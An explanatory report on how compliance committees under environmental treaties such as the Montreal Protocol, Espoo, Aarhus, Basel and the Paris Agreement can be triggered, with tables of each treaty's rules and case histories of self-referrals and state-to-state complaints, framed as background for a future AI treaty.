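# Who can start a compliance case under a treaty, and which routes rival states in AI would use

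## How treaty compliance committees work and who may start a case

Multilateral environmental agreements are treaties in which many states take on common duties to protect things none can protect alone, such as the ozone layer, the climate or the fish and wildlife of the high seas. Governments carry out most of these duties at home, for example by cutting production of a chemical, licensing shipments of hazardous waste or reporting their yearly emissions. Because some governments fall short, the parties to many of these treaties (a party is a state, or the European Union, that the treaty binds) have set up a compliance committee, a small body that examines whether parties meet their obligations and recommends help or other measures. Most of these committees are modelled on that of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that deplete the ozone layer. The Montreal committee took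 its settled form in 1992.

Each treaty has a rule, which lawyers call the trigger, on who may start a case before its committee and on what conditions. These rules differ a good deal between treaties, and the negotiators of any agreement on AI would have to write one.

### Why a committee is not a court

Compliance procedures, unlike courts, do not produce formally binding decisions, according to *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* (2024). The one possible exception is the enforcement branch of the committee under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and even that is doubtful because Article 18 of the Protocol allows binding consequences only through a formal amendment. In most treaties the committee reports to the governing body, the meeting of all parties, which adopts, changes or rejects its recommendations. But the committee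 of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change makes its own decisions and reports on them once a year.

The chapter gives two reasons for this softer design. First, states often break environmental treaties because they lack money, staff or technology, which a court judgment does not supply. Second, the duties are not reciprocal. If one country keeps producing a gas that thins the ozone layer, every country is slightly worse off and none has a special grievance, so a lawsuit between two states suits the problem badly. A lawsuit is still possible, because the Montreal procedure operates alongside the ordinary means of settling disputes under the Vienna Convention, the Montreal Protocol's parent treaty. The parties to a dispute must tell the governing body how it ended.

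Help is the usual outcome, but not the only one. In 1992 the Montreal parties agreed on a list of possible measures, from technical and financial assistance, through cautions, to the suspension of rights under the treaty, including trade rights. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Information and Experience Regarding Repeated Cases of Non-Compliance* (2007) reports that by 2004 no developing country found in breach had lost assistance or rights, and that the parties had rejected a proposal to treat a persistent offender as a "non-Party". The parties can also combine help with restrictions. After Russia and several neighbours announced in 1994 that they would miss their deadlines, the parties recommended international aid but implicitly confined Russia's exports of the controlled substances to former Soviet states that depended on them.

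Other treaties go further. Under CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, the parties' standing committee can recommend that members stop trading with a country in some or all listed species. According to the same survey, 37 countries faced such recommendations between 1985 and 2004. A government considering who may bring it before a committee will also consider what the committee's report can lead to.

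### From trigger to outcome

The text of the Montreal procedure, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), is short enough to follow from start to finish. The secretariat is the treaty's permanent staff, who collect the parties' reports and serve the committee.

A party that doubts another is meeting its obligations can write to the secretariat and attach information that supports its concern. Within two weeks the secretariat sends a copy to the other party, which has three months to reply, or longer if the circumstances require it. If no reply comes, the secretariat sends a reminder. The whole file goes to the committee no later than six months after the complaint arrived, even if the other party has not replied.

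The committee consists of ten states, which the governing body elects for two-year terms with geographical balance in mind. (Some other treaties choose individual experts instead; the UNECE Water Convention, on rivers and lakes that cross borders, has nine.) The committee normally meets twice a year. It establishes the facts and likely causes "as best it can" and looks for an amicable solution. It may ask for more information, but it may gather information on a party's territory only at that party's invitation. A state involved in the case may join the discussion but may not help draft or adopt the recommendations, even if it sits on the committee. The committee's report reaches all parties at least six weeks before their meeting, where they make the decision. With these intervals, a complaint can easily take a year to reach a decision.

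Cases that begin in other ways enter the same procedure at a later stage. When the secretariat notices a possible breach, it first asks the party for an explanation. If the party does not respond within three months, or if administrative and diplomatic contacts fail to settle the matter, the secretariat must include it in its report to the governing body and inform the committee. The procedure is shortest when a party reports its own failure. The party explains what has prevented it from complying despite its best efforts, and the secretariat passes the explanation on.

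A case seldom ends with the governing body's decision. Under the UNECE air-pollution convention, a 1979 treaty on pollution that drifts across borders in Europe and North America, Norway referred itself to the committee for failing to cut emissions of volatile organic compounds, the vapours that help to form smog. The committee followed the case year by year. In 2005 it calculated that on Norway's own timetable one part of the breach would last seven years, and the governing body adopted a decision expressing disappointment that Norway could not shorten that period. The Convention on Biological Diversity survey describes the use of stronger wording, from "note with concern" to "strongly urge", as a way to raise pressure gradually, alongside demands for timetables and lists of measures.

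### The routes

There are six ways for a case to begin, and the same names will serve for all the treaties.

- **Self-referral:** a party brings its own difficulty in complying to the committee, as Norway did.
- **Party complaint:** one party brings another party's conduct to the committee. In September 2019 Montenegro started a case against Albania over small hydropower plants on a river the two countries share, under the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on assessing environmental harm across borders.
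- **Secretariat referral:** the secretariat brings a party's apparent failure to the committee, for example when a country's reported use of an ozone-depleting chemical exceeds its limit and the government does not explain why.
- **Committee initiative:** the committee opens a case itself, on information it has received, such as a letter from a local association about a dam that a government approved without consulting its neighbour. Kyoto has a variant in which teams of experts check each industrialised country's emissions reports and pass any problem they find to the committee.
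- **Automatic trigger:** a rule obliges the committee to open a case once a defined fact is established. If a country has not submitted a national climate plan, the Paris committee must take the matter up.
- **Public complaint:** a person or non-governmental organisation starts the case. A residents' group might write to the committee of the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on the public's rights to environmental information, participation and access to justice, because a ministry had refused to release the file on a planned incinerator.

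Many committees will read information from a citizen or an agency, but sending it does not give the sender a right to a case. The Montreal committee may consider information from other sources if the secretariat forwards it. In the review that led to the 1998 text, one proposal would have let the staff of the treaty's aid fund, the agencies that carry out its projects "or any other source" bring concerns to the committee. Views on it differed, according to a record from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, and the parties adopted a paragraph on referrals that names only the secretariat.

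Some treaties also require standing, which means the complainant must show an interest in the case before the committee accepts its complaint. Without this requirement, any party may complain about any other.

### The rules, treaty by treaty

The table lists the rules in rough order of age, with the year of the text each row describes. The Montreal row follows the 1998 procedure, and the air-pollution row follows the Convention on Biological Diversity survey. The other rows are working summaries of the texts they name. Governing bodies sometimes amend these procedures, so anyone relying on a row should read the current decision first, especially where there is a question mark.

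| Treaty and text | Self-referral | Party complaint, and the standing it requires | Secretariat referral | Committee initiative, expert reports or automatic trigger | Public complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone), 1998 procedure | Yes | Yes; none, but supporting information | Yes | No | No |
| UNECE air-pollution convention, rules as of 2007 | Yes | Yes; none | Yes | No, though the committee reviews all parties' reporting | No |
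| Aarhus Convention (public rights), decision I/7, 2002 | Yes | Yes; none | Yes | Committee initiative | Yes |
| Basel Convention (hazardous waste), decision VI/12, 2002 | Yes | Yes; direct involvement with the other party under the convention | Yes, on reporting duties | No (?) | No |
| Cartagena Protocol (genetically modified organisms), decision BS-I/7, 2004 | Yes | Yes; the breach affects the complainant or is likely to | No | Not in 2004; later, on national reports, to offer help (?) | No |
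| Espoo Convention (cross-border impact assessment), decision III/2, 2004 | Yes | Yes; none | No | Committee initiative | No |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate), decision 27/CMP.1, 2005 | Yes | Yes; none, but supporting information | No | Reports of expert review teams | No |
| Minamata Convention (mercury), Article 15, 2013 | Yes | No | No | Committee, on national reports or at the governing body's request | No |
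| Paris Agreement (climate), decision 20/CMA.1, 2018 | Yes | No | No | Automatic for missing plans and reports; with the party's consent for serious, persistent inconsistencies in reports | No |
| Rotterdam Convention (trade in hazardous chemicals), Annex VII, 2019 | Yes | Yes; the breach directly affects the complainant or is likely to | No | Committee, on information from the secretariat | No |
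| Escazú Agreement (public rights, Latin America and the Caribbean), decision I/3, 2022 | Yes | Yes; none (?) | ? | ? | Yes |
| Stockholm Convention (persistent pollutants), decision of 2023 | Yes | Yes (?); a directly affected party (?) | ? | Committee, on national reports (?) | No |
| High-seas biodiversity agreement, Article 55, 2023 | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The entries for the high-seas agreement are open because the agreement creates a committee but leaves its working rules to the governing body's first meeting, due within a year of the agreement's entry into force in January 2026. The rules for air pollution may also have changed. In December 2024 the parties were due to consider a proposed new mandate for their committee, to replace one from 2012, and a paper on making case referrals more efficient, according to UNECE's *Annotated provisional agenda for the forty-fourth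 session* (2024). The EU agreed that the mandate needed revision and submitted its own changes, according to the Council of the European Union's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution (CLRTAP)* (2025). UNEP's *Compliance-Related Texts and Decisions of Selected Multilateral Environmental Agreements* contains the wording of the older procedures for Montreal, Basel, Cartagena and Kyoto, which UNEP compiled partly to help states that were negotiating new ones.

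### What newer treaties dropped and added

Self-referral is the only one of Montreal's three original routes that appears in every treaty in the table whose rules are settled. The party complaint was the first route to be narrowed. Basel requires the complainant to be directly involved with the other party, which for waste shipments would ordinarily mean that it exported or received the shipment or lay on its route. Cartagena and Rotterdam require that the breach affect the complainant. That test works for a cargo of seeds or pesticides crossing a particular border, but it makes much less sense for a treaty on the ozone layer or the climate, where either every party or none would qualify.

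Minamata and Paris then replaced the party complaint with the reports that all parties must already file. Paris is the clearest example, since its committee must act when a plan or report is missing, which nobody needs to argue about, but may not judge the plan's content. The committee therefore has no ground for a case against a country that submits a weak target on time. This trigger could be called stronger or weaker than a party complaint, depending on whether the obligation that matters most is to report or to cut emissions.

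Secretariats have also been losing the right to bring cases. *Non-Compliance Procedures and Mechanisms and the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Treves, Pineschi and colleagues, 2009) lists this right among the routes in the drafts then under negotiation for both Rotterdam and Stockholm. In the Rotterdam annex that the parties adopted ten years later, the secretariat instead passes information to the committee, which decides whether to pursue it. The practical difference may be small, but it spares the staff from appearing to accuse a government they serve.

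Later procedures added other routes. Many now let the committee start a case itself in some form, which the Montreal procedure does not, and the Aarhus and Escazú agreements let members of the public bring cases. In 2012 the UNECE Water Convention added an advisory procedure, in which a state can ask the committee for advice without alleging a breach, even about a problem with a neighbour. In November 2019 Montenegro also wrote to the Water Convention's committee about the same Albanian power plants, in a letter that did not make clear whether it was a complaint or a request for advice. The committee treated it as a request for advice and Albania agreed to take part, but the committee kept open the option of starting a case itself later.

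Treaties have not retreated steadily from confrontation. Rotterdam kept the party complaint in 2019, six years after Minamata had dropped it. Access is widest in regional treaties about the public's own rights, where it is natural for the holders of those rights to be able to complain, and narrowest in two global treaties, so the effects of age, region and subject are hard to separate. *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* bases the legitimacy of the newer procedures on their focus on helping parties comply and on the absence of far-reaching suspensions of a party's rights. On that view, states should have no reason to fear a committee that can only help. They have still fought over who may bring cases to it, perhaps because an official finding of breach is unwelcome even when the remedy is only assistance, such as training.

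Each additional route for starting a case makes it more likely that someone will bring a breach forward. It may also discourage governments from ratifying, because it adds a way for their own conduct to be examined. A treaty can examine only the states that have joined. Positions on who should be able to start a case differ in how they weigh these two effects.

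## The case for self-referral: a state reports its own difficulty

Governments accept self-referral more readily than any other route, and its defenders think they are right to. Defenders argue that most breaches happen because a government lacks money, staff or time. If so, an accusation will not repair them, and it may lead the government to hide its figures or leave the treaty. A government that can ask for help without being accused has a reason to come forward, and once it does, the other parties know what is wrong and can do something about it.

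### The capacity theory of breach

The best-known version of this claim comes from two American lawyers, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argued that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, because each has had the chance to protect its interests in the negotiations and because following an adopted rule takes officials less effort than reassessing it every time. They traced most breaches to three causes other than intent. Treaty language is often vague, so governments acting in good faith read it differently. Some governments cannot do what they promised, since even a simple ban on a chemical requires a ministry to write regulations, find the firms that use it and inspect them. Large economic changes also take years, so a state on its way to compliance may still appear to be in breach at an early deadline.

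Chayes and Chayes therefore preferred what they called management to sanctions, which are expensive for the countries that impose them and which governments rarely agree to use. Management meant regular reports, reviews, discussion with the state that has fallen behind, and technical and financial help. They still thought pressure was necessary. A state that keeps failing has to keep explaining itself to partners whose cooperation it needs on other matters, and they expected this to persuade most governments to comply.

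Cardesa-Salzmann (2012), in *Constitutionalising Secondary Rules in Global Environmental Regimes*, places the Montreal procedure and its successors in this tradition. He also records a second argument for it, which is that environmental damage is often irreparable, so a procedure that assigns responsibility afterwards comes too late. Self-referral suits a breach that has not happened yet, because a government is usually the first to know that it will miss a deadline. The Basel rules let a party refer itself when it concludes that, despite its best efforts, it is or will be unable to comply.

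### The argument in the Basel and Paris negotiations

Supporters of self-referral have also used this reasoning to keep party complaints out. During the negotiations on the Basel committee, Australia argued in 2000 that a right to raise other parties' performance would not fit the mechanism's "consultative, non-confrontational nature". It also argued that compliance should not depend on threats, according to *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees*, a study of why parties so seldom complain about one another. After long and heated debate, the parties reached a compromise that did not satisfy all of them. They kept the party complaint in the restricted form described earlier and required the two parties involved to first try to resolve the matter between themselves. The drafts of the Rotterdam Convention and of the 2001 treaty on plant genetic resources also put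 the party complaint in square brackets, which usually mark text that negotiators have not agreed on.

According to the same study, which draws on interviews with three participants, many governments in the Paris negotiations would at first accept only self-referral. Some parties "shut down immediately" the idea of letting one party bring a complaint against another, and its supporters turned to proposals with a better chance. A proposal for referral by the secretariat also failed, and negotiators never seriously considered cases brought by non-governmental organisations. A May 2017 note by the chairs of the talks recorded the objection that routes other than self-referral could make the committee "politicized, adversarial, intrusive and redundant". The one substantial addition was the committee's power to open cases itself, which the parties accepted in Katowice in 2018.

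Supporters of a stronger committee also had a complaint about self-referral. One negotiator recalled insisting that the committee must not become a cash machine, to which a state could say "I have problems, give me money". If self-referral were the only route, the committee would hear only from states that wanted something from it, and other governments could not tell their publics what happened to a state that broke the rules and kept quiet.

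The Montreal procedure offers a simpler challenge to Australia's assumption that merely having a complaint route would change the character of the committee and deter states from bringing their own problems to it. That procedure has contained both routes since 1992, and governments referred themselves within a few years. The Paris negotiators may still have been right about what their own treaty could bear, since climate commitments affect far more of an economy than a list of refrigerants does. But the interviews record only what governments would accept, so they don't show how a complaint route would have affected self-referrals.

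### What a government gains and what it risks

Suppose an environment ministry learns two years before a deadline that the country's only factory making a banned chemical cannot convert in time. If the ministry keeps quiet, the factory's output will still appear in the country's yearly report, and the secretariat will ask for an explanation. The case may reach the committee anyway, and the government would then have to explain both the breach and its silence. States gain less by keeping quiet when reporting is more detailed and reliable.

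If the ministry refers its own country, the first possible gain is money. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays for developing countries to switch to other chemicals. According to Cardesa-Salzmann, the fund and the UN agencies that carry out its projects must review their policies towards a party in breach in light of the committee's recommendations and the parties' decisions. A country that wins the committee's support can therefore expect that support to influence how the fund and the agencies treat it.

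Self-referral also gives the state more time, because the committee can work out a new timetable with the government. A state that is meeting an agreed timetable is in a better position than one that has missed a deadline. The committee also begins with the government's own account of its efforts, which makes assistance the natural response and a caution or a loss of rights harder to justify. The responsible ministry may gain at home as well, since it can show the finance ministry a plan that other countries are watching.

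But a government that refers itself puts an admission on the record and cannot control what follows. The committee may review the case every year, and the parties may attach conditions to their help or restrict trade. A rich country faces these drawbacks with no prospect of aid. Self-referral therefore appeals most to a government that cannot hide its shortfall and needs outside money, provided the committee has some influence over where the money goes.

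### Montreal and the air-pollution convention

In the mid-1990s the countries of the former Soviet bloc were in this position. They counted as industrialised, so they had to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by January 1996. Their economies had collapsed, and they could not draw on the Multilateral Fund, which serves developing countries. Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine jointly declared that they could not all meet the deadline and asked for special treatment. The committee handled the declaration as a self-referral.

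In 1995 the parties adopted a decision on Russia, the largest producer of the five, that combined aid with the export limits described earlier. Russia objected to those limits, but the other parties went ahead. Cardesa-Salzmann calls the trade restrictions severe and doubts that they count as a suspension of rights under the procedure. Aid to countries in transition came mainly through the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects. Russia stopped making CFCs around the end of 2000, about five years late.

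The case supports the main argument for self-referral, since Russia, a large producer, came forward, accepted supervision and eventually complied. It gives less support to the idea that self-referral protects a state from harsher measures. Russia still faced restrictions after reporting itself, and a government studying the case would learn that the parties may set the terms of help without its consent.

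Most later Montreal cases have involved developing countries, which have usually received technical and financial assistance designed for each country. Cases against developed countries were rare by 2012. Cardesa-Salzmann found only one in which the parties had issued a caution, to Greece in 2007, and Greece received no assistance. He sorts the cases by type of country, not by who started them, so he gives no total for self-referrals.

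Norway's case under the air-pollution convention, described above, is a useful exception because Norway needed no aid. It could gain time and a reputation for candour by reporting itself, but the parties publicly expressed their disappointment. A wealthy state may well accept that trade-off when its emissions figures are public. Norway's problem was also one of time in the sense Chayes and Chayes meant, because it was reducing its emissions, but too slowly.

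### Basel's implementation fund

Self-referral went unused in the early years of the Basel Convention's compliance committee, which had little money to offer. The parties established the committee in 2002, and by their ninth meeting, in 2008, it had received no cases by any route. The committee's explanations included a lack of resources to help parties found to be in difficulty and the narrow powers of the secretariat, which the parties later widened.

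By April 2024, two parties to the Basel Convention had referred themselves, in cases since resolved, and no party had complained about another, according to the convention's own account of its cases. The first self-referral came between the parties' ninth and tenth meetings, as did nine referrals from the secretariat. At the tenth meeting, in 2011, the parties let the committee allocate money from an implementation fund to countries with an approved compliance action plan, a list of steps that the country itself draws up. Colombia, Japan, Norway and Switzerland paid into the fund.

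The fund has helped Bhutan, Cabo Verde, the Central African Republic, Eritrea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Oman, Swaziland (now Eswatini) and Togo. The list does not distinguish countries that referred themselves from those that the secretariat referred. The secretariat's cases concerned basic administrative duties, such as naming an authority to handle waste shipments or submitting a yearly report. These are the failures that the capacity theory explains best, since a country gains almost nothing by not naming an authority.

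Yet even with the money on offer, there was only one further self-referral in more than a decade. This suggests that access to a small fund is a weak incentive, or that the governments with the least capacity do not know the route exists. Under the Cartagena Protocol, no party had brought the committee a case of any kind by 2012, eight years after it began work.

Cardesa-Salzmann attributes this contrast to the type of obligation. He thinks the procedures work where each party owes a duty to all the others, as with ozone, and add little where the duties are between an exporter and an importer. That is plausible for party complaints, but for self-referral, money seems at least as likely a cause. Montreal has by far the larger fund, and its limits are exact numbers, so a government can tell early that it will exceed them.

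### Paris: many difficulties and no volunteers

Under the Paris Agreement, a state may refer itself to the committee over any provision by making a written submission. The committee cannot open a case over a missed emissions target, so only the state's own government could bring one.

There is no sign that any state has referred itself to the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee (PAICC). No self-referral appears in PAICC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025), its *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026), which covers July 2026, or its *Provisional Agenda and Annotations* (2026) for the following September. The first warnings, which went to the Vatican and one other government in 2023, came from the committee, as Climate Home News reported in *Paris agreement’s police force begins with rebuke to Vatican*. In 2025 alone the committee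 opened 208 cases, 171 about new national climate plans and 37 about missing reports, according to *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026), a summary from the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC).

The measures and money available to the committee help to explain this. *The Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee (PAICC)*, a presentation by the committee's two chairs (AlJubran and Werksman, 2025), lists the possible measures: a dialogue, help in approaching the bodies that provide finance and technology, recommendations, an action plan, and findings of fact. The committee has no fund to distribute, and in 2025 it held its consultations online because it lacked the money to hold them in person. A government that wants climate finance can go straight to the institutions that have it.

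The replies to the committee's letters are the best recent evidence on the capacity theory. States mentioned late or insufficient funding, missing emissions data, too few experts, slow approval at home, changes of government and armed conflict. Chayes and Chayes would predict most of these. But they are the states' own explanations, given after the committee had written to them, and a government that had delayed its plan for political reasons could give the same ones. Only four states took part in the consultations of autumn 2025. Some said they had received support for their plans and reports, and others said the support was not enough.

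### Deliberate breach

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the main challenge to the managerial view in their 1996 article *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that states mostly comply with treaties and that penalties are rare, but disputed the inference that penalties are unnecessary. Many treaties ask for little more than governments would have done anyway, so compliance with them is no evidence of how states would treat harder ones. As a treaty demands more, each party usually gains more by cheating while the others comply, so something must make cheating unprofitable.

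In simplified form, a state will keep its promise if

g < p × c

where g is what it gains by breaking the promise, p is the chance that the other parties find out and respond, and c is the cost of their response. Help works on g. If converting a factory costs 10 million dollars and a fund pays 9 million, the gain from not converting falls to 1 million, and mild embarrassment may be enough to outweigh it. But if the state breaks the rule in order to take 10 million dollars of export sales from a competitor, a grant for new equipment leaves g almost where it was. Such a state also has no reason to refer itself, because its advantage lasts only while the others do not know.

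Defenders of the managerial view can reasonably reply that help can show whether a state is unable or unwilling to comply, which is hard to tell at first. A state that has received money, advice and a new timetable and still does not comply can no longer plead incapacity, and the parties can then move to stronger measures with less disagreement. Defenders can also point to the Montreal Protocol, which relied mostly on assistance even though it required countries to give up whole families of industrial chemicals. Critics can answer that the parties also had trade restrictions in reserve and used them against Russia. The treaty's success is therefore poor evidence that help alone is enough.

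The reply also works only for states that come before the committee, and self-referral alone will not bring deliberate offenders there. It may also miss other states. A government that reads a vague rule in its own favour does not think it has anything to refer. A rich government has less reason to refer itself, because it can expect scrutiny and no money. The weakest administrations may lack the officials to write a submission or even answer a letter, which is a problem for the theory because it offers self-referral to precisely these states.

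In July 2026 the Paris Agreement's committee noted that 12 states with overdue plans or reports had not answered any of its messages, despite several reminders. It later named three of them, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea, in its annual report, according to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*, which relays an article by Climate Home News. The committee said it wanted to encourage them to engage, and invited all three to a meeting in early 2027 to discuss what was delaying them.

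## The case for letting one party complain about another

A government that breaks a treaty on purpose will not refer itself to the committee, but another government may notice the breach and report it. Supporters of party complaints argue that each party legally owes its duties to all the others, and that without this route some breaches would never reach a committee. Governments had filed only twelve such complaints by early 2024, which is a small sample but enough to show what happens when a government files one.

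### Duties owed to all parties

Many treaty duties are owed by one state to another. If one country breaks a promise to lower its tariff on another's steel, the second country loses sales and is the natural one to object. Many environmental duties, such as those that protect the ozone layer, are not reciprocal in this way.

Lawyers call a duty of this kind an obligation *erga omnes partes*, Latin for "towards all the parties". Each party owes it to every other because the treaty protects an interest they share. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, a state directly injured by a breach can demand reparation for itself. Any other party can demand that the breach stop and ask for reparation on behalf of those harmed.

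The International Court of Justice has applied the same idea. In 2012 it allowed Belgium to sue Senegal under the convention against torture for failing to prosecute Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, without requiring Belgium to show an injury of its own. In 2022 it allowed The Gambia to proceed against Myanmar under the genocide convention, although the alleged victims were not Gambian.

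*State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* extends this reasoning to compliance committees. Many duties in environmental treaties are arguably of this type, so every party has a legal interest in seeing the others keep them. Lawsuits are a poor fit for these treaties because there is no specially injured state to bring them. That is also a reason to let any party complain to a committee, since no state could do so if the right were limited to injured states.

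The argument shows that a party complaint is legitimate, but states can still agree to leave this route out of a treaty, as they did in the Paris Agreement. A right to complain about a distant country's breach also does not give any government a motive to use it.

### Governments as guardians of the treaty

According to the same study, the party complaint is mainly meant to make states themselves responsible for seeing that every party carries out the treaty. If only the secretariat or the committee can raise a breach, the parties that wrote the rules can leave this awkward task to officials who depend on them for their budget and mandate.

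Governments are also well equipped to bring complaints. They have environment ministries, monitoring stations, embassies and lawyers, and can pursue a case for longer than most private groups can. A complaining government can check the other side's account against its own records and object when a date or a document is wrong. The study adds that the procedure need not be hostile, because two states may oppose each other in a case meant to protect something all the parties value.

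The practical argument concerns breaches that nobody brings forward. If several routes are open and each has its own independent chance p of bringing a given breach to the committee, the chance that the breach goes unexamined is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) ...

Suppose, using invented figures, that self-referral has a one in ten chance of catching a breach and secretariat referral has a four in ten chance. Then 54 per cent of such breaches go unexamined (0.9 × 0.6). Adding a party complaint with a one in twenty chance lowers that to about 51 per cent, a small gain. But some breaches do not appear in any report to the secretariat, and the government responsible does not want to admit them. For these, the first two chances are close to zero, and a complaint by another party may be the only route left.

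Letting one party complain about another can reveal breaches that routine reports miss. For example, a government that approves a dam without consulting the country downstream breaks a duty to notify and consult. No yearly table of emissions or waste shipments would show this, but the country downstream is likely to hear of it. This argument is weaker under treaties that let the committee open a case itself or let residents complain, because a letter from a local association may reach the committee first.

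### The count

By early 2024, according to *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees*, parties had complained about one another nine times under the Espoo Convention, twice under Aarhus and once under Kyoto. No other environmental committee had received a party complaint. The table lists the eight complaints whose parties and subject are known, and groups the other four.

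| Complaint | Treaty | Filed | Subject | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania about Ukraine | Aarhus | 2004 | Public participation in planning the Bystroe canal | Findings in February 2005 |
| Romania about Ukraine | Espoo | First complaint under the treaty | Cross-border effects of the same canal | Ukraine still in breach, September 2023 |
| South Africa, for the G77 and China, about 15 states | Kyoto | 2006 | Overdue progress reports | Dismissed; closed for Latvia and Slovenia |
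| Lithuania about Belarus | Espoo | 2011 | Ostrovets nuclear power plant | Committee still following the case, September 2023 |
| Lithuania about Belarus | Aarhus | March 2015 | Access to information on the same plant | Breach found |
| Montenegro about Albania | Espoo | September 2019 | Hydropower on the Cijevna River | No longer pending, September 2023 |
| Montenegro about Bosnia and Herzegovina | Espoo and its protocol | December 2020 | Buk Bijela hydropower plant | Revised draft findings, September 2023 |
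| Belarus about Poland | Espoo | April 2023 | Barrier in the Białowieża Forest | Findings issued by June 2026 |
| Four others | Espoo | Before December 2020 | Large projects with effects across a border | Not listed here |

The Espoo figure matches the committee's own numbering. UNECE's *Report of the Implementation Committee on its fifty-seventh session* (2023) lists Belarus's complaint about Poland as number nine and the most recent. UNECE is the UN's regional commission for Europe, under which governments negotiated both Espoo and Aarhus. In a June 2026 statement to Espoo's working group, the EU mentioned the Polish case and no newer complaint, but the statement was not a list of cases, so the total of nine is firm only up to September 2023.

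*Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*, by Andrusevych and Kern, explains that the committee numbers party complaints separately from complaints by the public and referrals by the secretariat. Lithuania's 2015 complaint was the second from a party, eleven years after Romania's.

The zero for the Basel Convention comes from the convention's own account of its cases, which ran to April 2024. The zero for the Montreal Protocol comes from the 2024 study. The Montreal zero is more striking because that route has been open for more than thirty years and does not require standing.

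Counting complaints also overstates the number of separate matters. Romania and Lithuania each complained to two committees about one project, so the twelve complaints concern at most ten matters.

### Romania and the Bystroe canal

In 2004 Ukraine was building a deep-water shipping canal through its part of the Danube Delta to the Black Sea. Romania, which shares the delta, complained to the Aarhus committee over the public's rights and to the Espoo committee over the harm the canal might do across the border.

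Romania told the Aarhus committee that Ukraine had kept local and international non-governmental organisations out of the planning. Romania was complaining partly on behalf of Ukraine's own public, which is closer to a state guarding a shared rule than a claim of damage alone would be. The committee adopted findings against Ukraine in February 2005, at most fourteen months after the complaint.

The Espoo case took far longer. The parties took up their committee's findings at a meeting in Bucharest in May 2008, and UNECE published them as an annex to the parties' decision on compliance. The case was still open in September 2023, when the committee concluded that Ukraine was still in breach, despite the steps it had taken and allowing for the difficulties of the war.

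Those steps were the main change the case produced. Ukraine signed an agreement with Romania in November 2022, and in May 2023 it sent Romania the environmental assessment for a new project to rebuild the canal's facilities, on which Romania then held public consultations. Nineteen years after first complaining, Romania was being consulted about work on the canal in the way it had originally asked. It is hard to say how much of this the committee caused, since Ukraine had other reasons to want good relations with Romania in 2022. But the complaint had kept the matter on the agenda of successive meetings of the parties, and the committee's draft for the December 2023 meeting again dealt with Ukraine.

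### Lithuania and the Ostrovets nuclear plant

Belarus chose to build its first nuclear power plant at Ostrovets, close to the Lithuanian border and about 50 kilometres from Vilnius. Lithuania complained under Espoo in 2011 that Belarus had not properly assessed the plant's possible effects on Lithuania. In March 2015 it added a complaint under Aarhus, claiming that Belarus had denied Lithuanian citizens detailed information while preparing and building the plant.

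The Aarhus committee concluded that Belarus had failed to comply with several provisions of the convention and recommended that it change its laws, regulations and administrative practice. *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* cites this case as proof that a committee can give a complaining state a clear statement that the other side broke the rules, which is what it would want from a judge.

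The Espoo case was still running in September 2023, twelve years after the complaint. Both governments were sending the committee yearly reports and commenting on each other's, and the committee then finished another draft decision on Belarus for the parties. This gave Lithuania a continuing chance to contest what Belarus told the committee, which a single finding would not have done.

Belarus built the plant despite Lithuania's opposition, and its first reactor began supplying electricity in November 2020. However, neither treaty gives a committee the power to stop a project. Espoo requires a government to assess, notify and consult, and a government that does so properly may still build. A fairer test is whether Belarus consulted Lithuania as the convention requires. The result was poor by that test too, since the committee was still preparing decisions on the matter almost three years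 after the reactor started.

### Montenegro's two hydropower complaints

In its 2019 complaint about the Albanian hydropower plants on the Cijevna, Montenegro claimed that Albania had not considered the possible harm to Montenegrin territory and people. The 2024 study describes how the case began but not how it ended. In 2023 the committee was following up five country decisions from the parties' December 2020 meeting, none of which concerned Albania. By September 2023 the only complaints still before the committee concerned Bosnia and Herzegovina and Poland.

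Montenegro's second complaint shows in more detail how such a case proceeds. On 11 December 2020 Montenegro wrote to the Espoo committee about Buk Bijela, a dam almost 58 metres high that Bosnia and Herzegovina plans to build on the Drina River. The reservoir would stretch 11.5 kilometres upstream to the border with Montenegro, but not across it. Montenegro claimed that Bosnia and Herzegovina had not notified it of the project, let it take part in the environmental assessment or supplied the relevant information. It also complained under Espoo's protocol on strategic environmental assessment, which covers plans and programmes, because it had not been consulted on the wider hydropower scheme for the upper Drina.

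The secretariat forwarded the complaint within a week. Bosnia and Herzegovina answered that the dam mattered to its economy and would also repair damage from Piva, a Montenegrin hydropower plant upstream. It said Piva leaves too little water in the river during long dry periods and sends a wave of 240 cubic metres per second downstream when the plant starts up.

In March 2022 the committee heard and questioned both delegations. It agreed on draft findings that December, sent them to both governments for comment, and revised them in early 2023. In May Montenegro objected that Bosnia and Herzegovina had given it no deadline for comments during an earlier assessment in 2012 and 2013. Bosnia and Herzegovina replied that the two sides had agreed on the dates orally at a meeting in Banja Luka on 30 November 2012. Montenegro denied this and said it had received no minutes or written confirmation.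 In September 2023 the committee revised its findings again in light of this exchange, for the parties to consider in December, three years after the complaint.

An official of a treaty body could hardly have known what two delegations had agreed in Banja Luka eleven years earlier. The case for party complaints is strong here because the other government was the only participant that could challenge the account.

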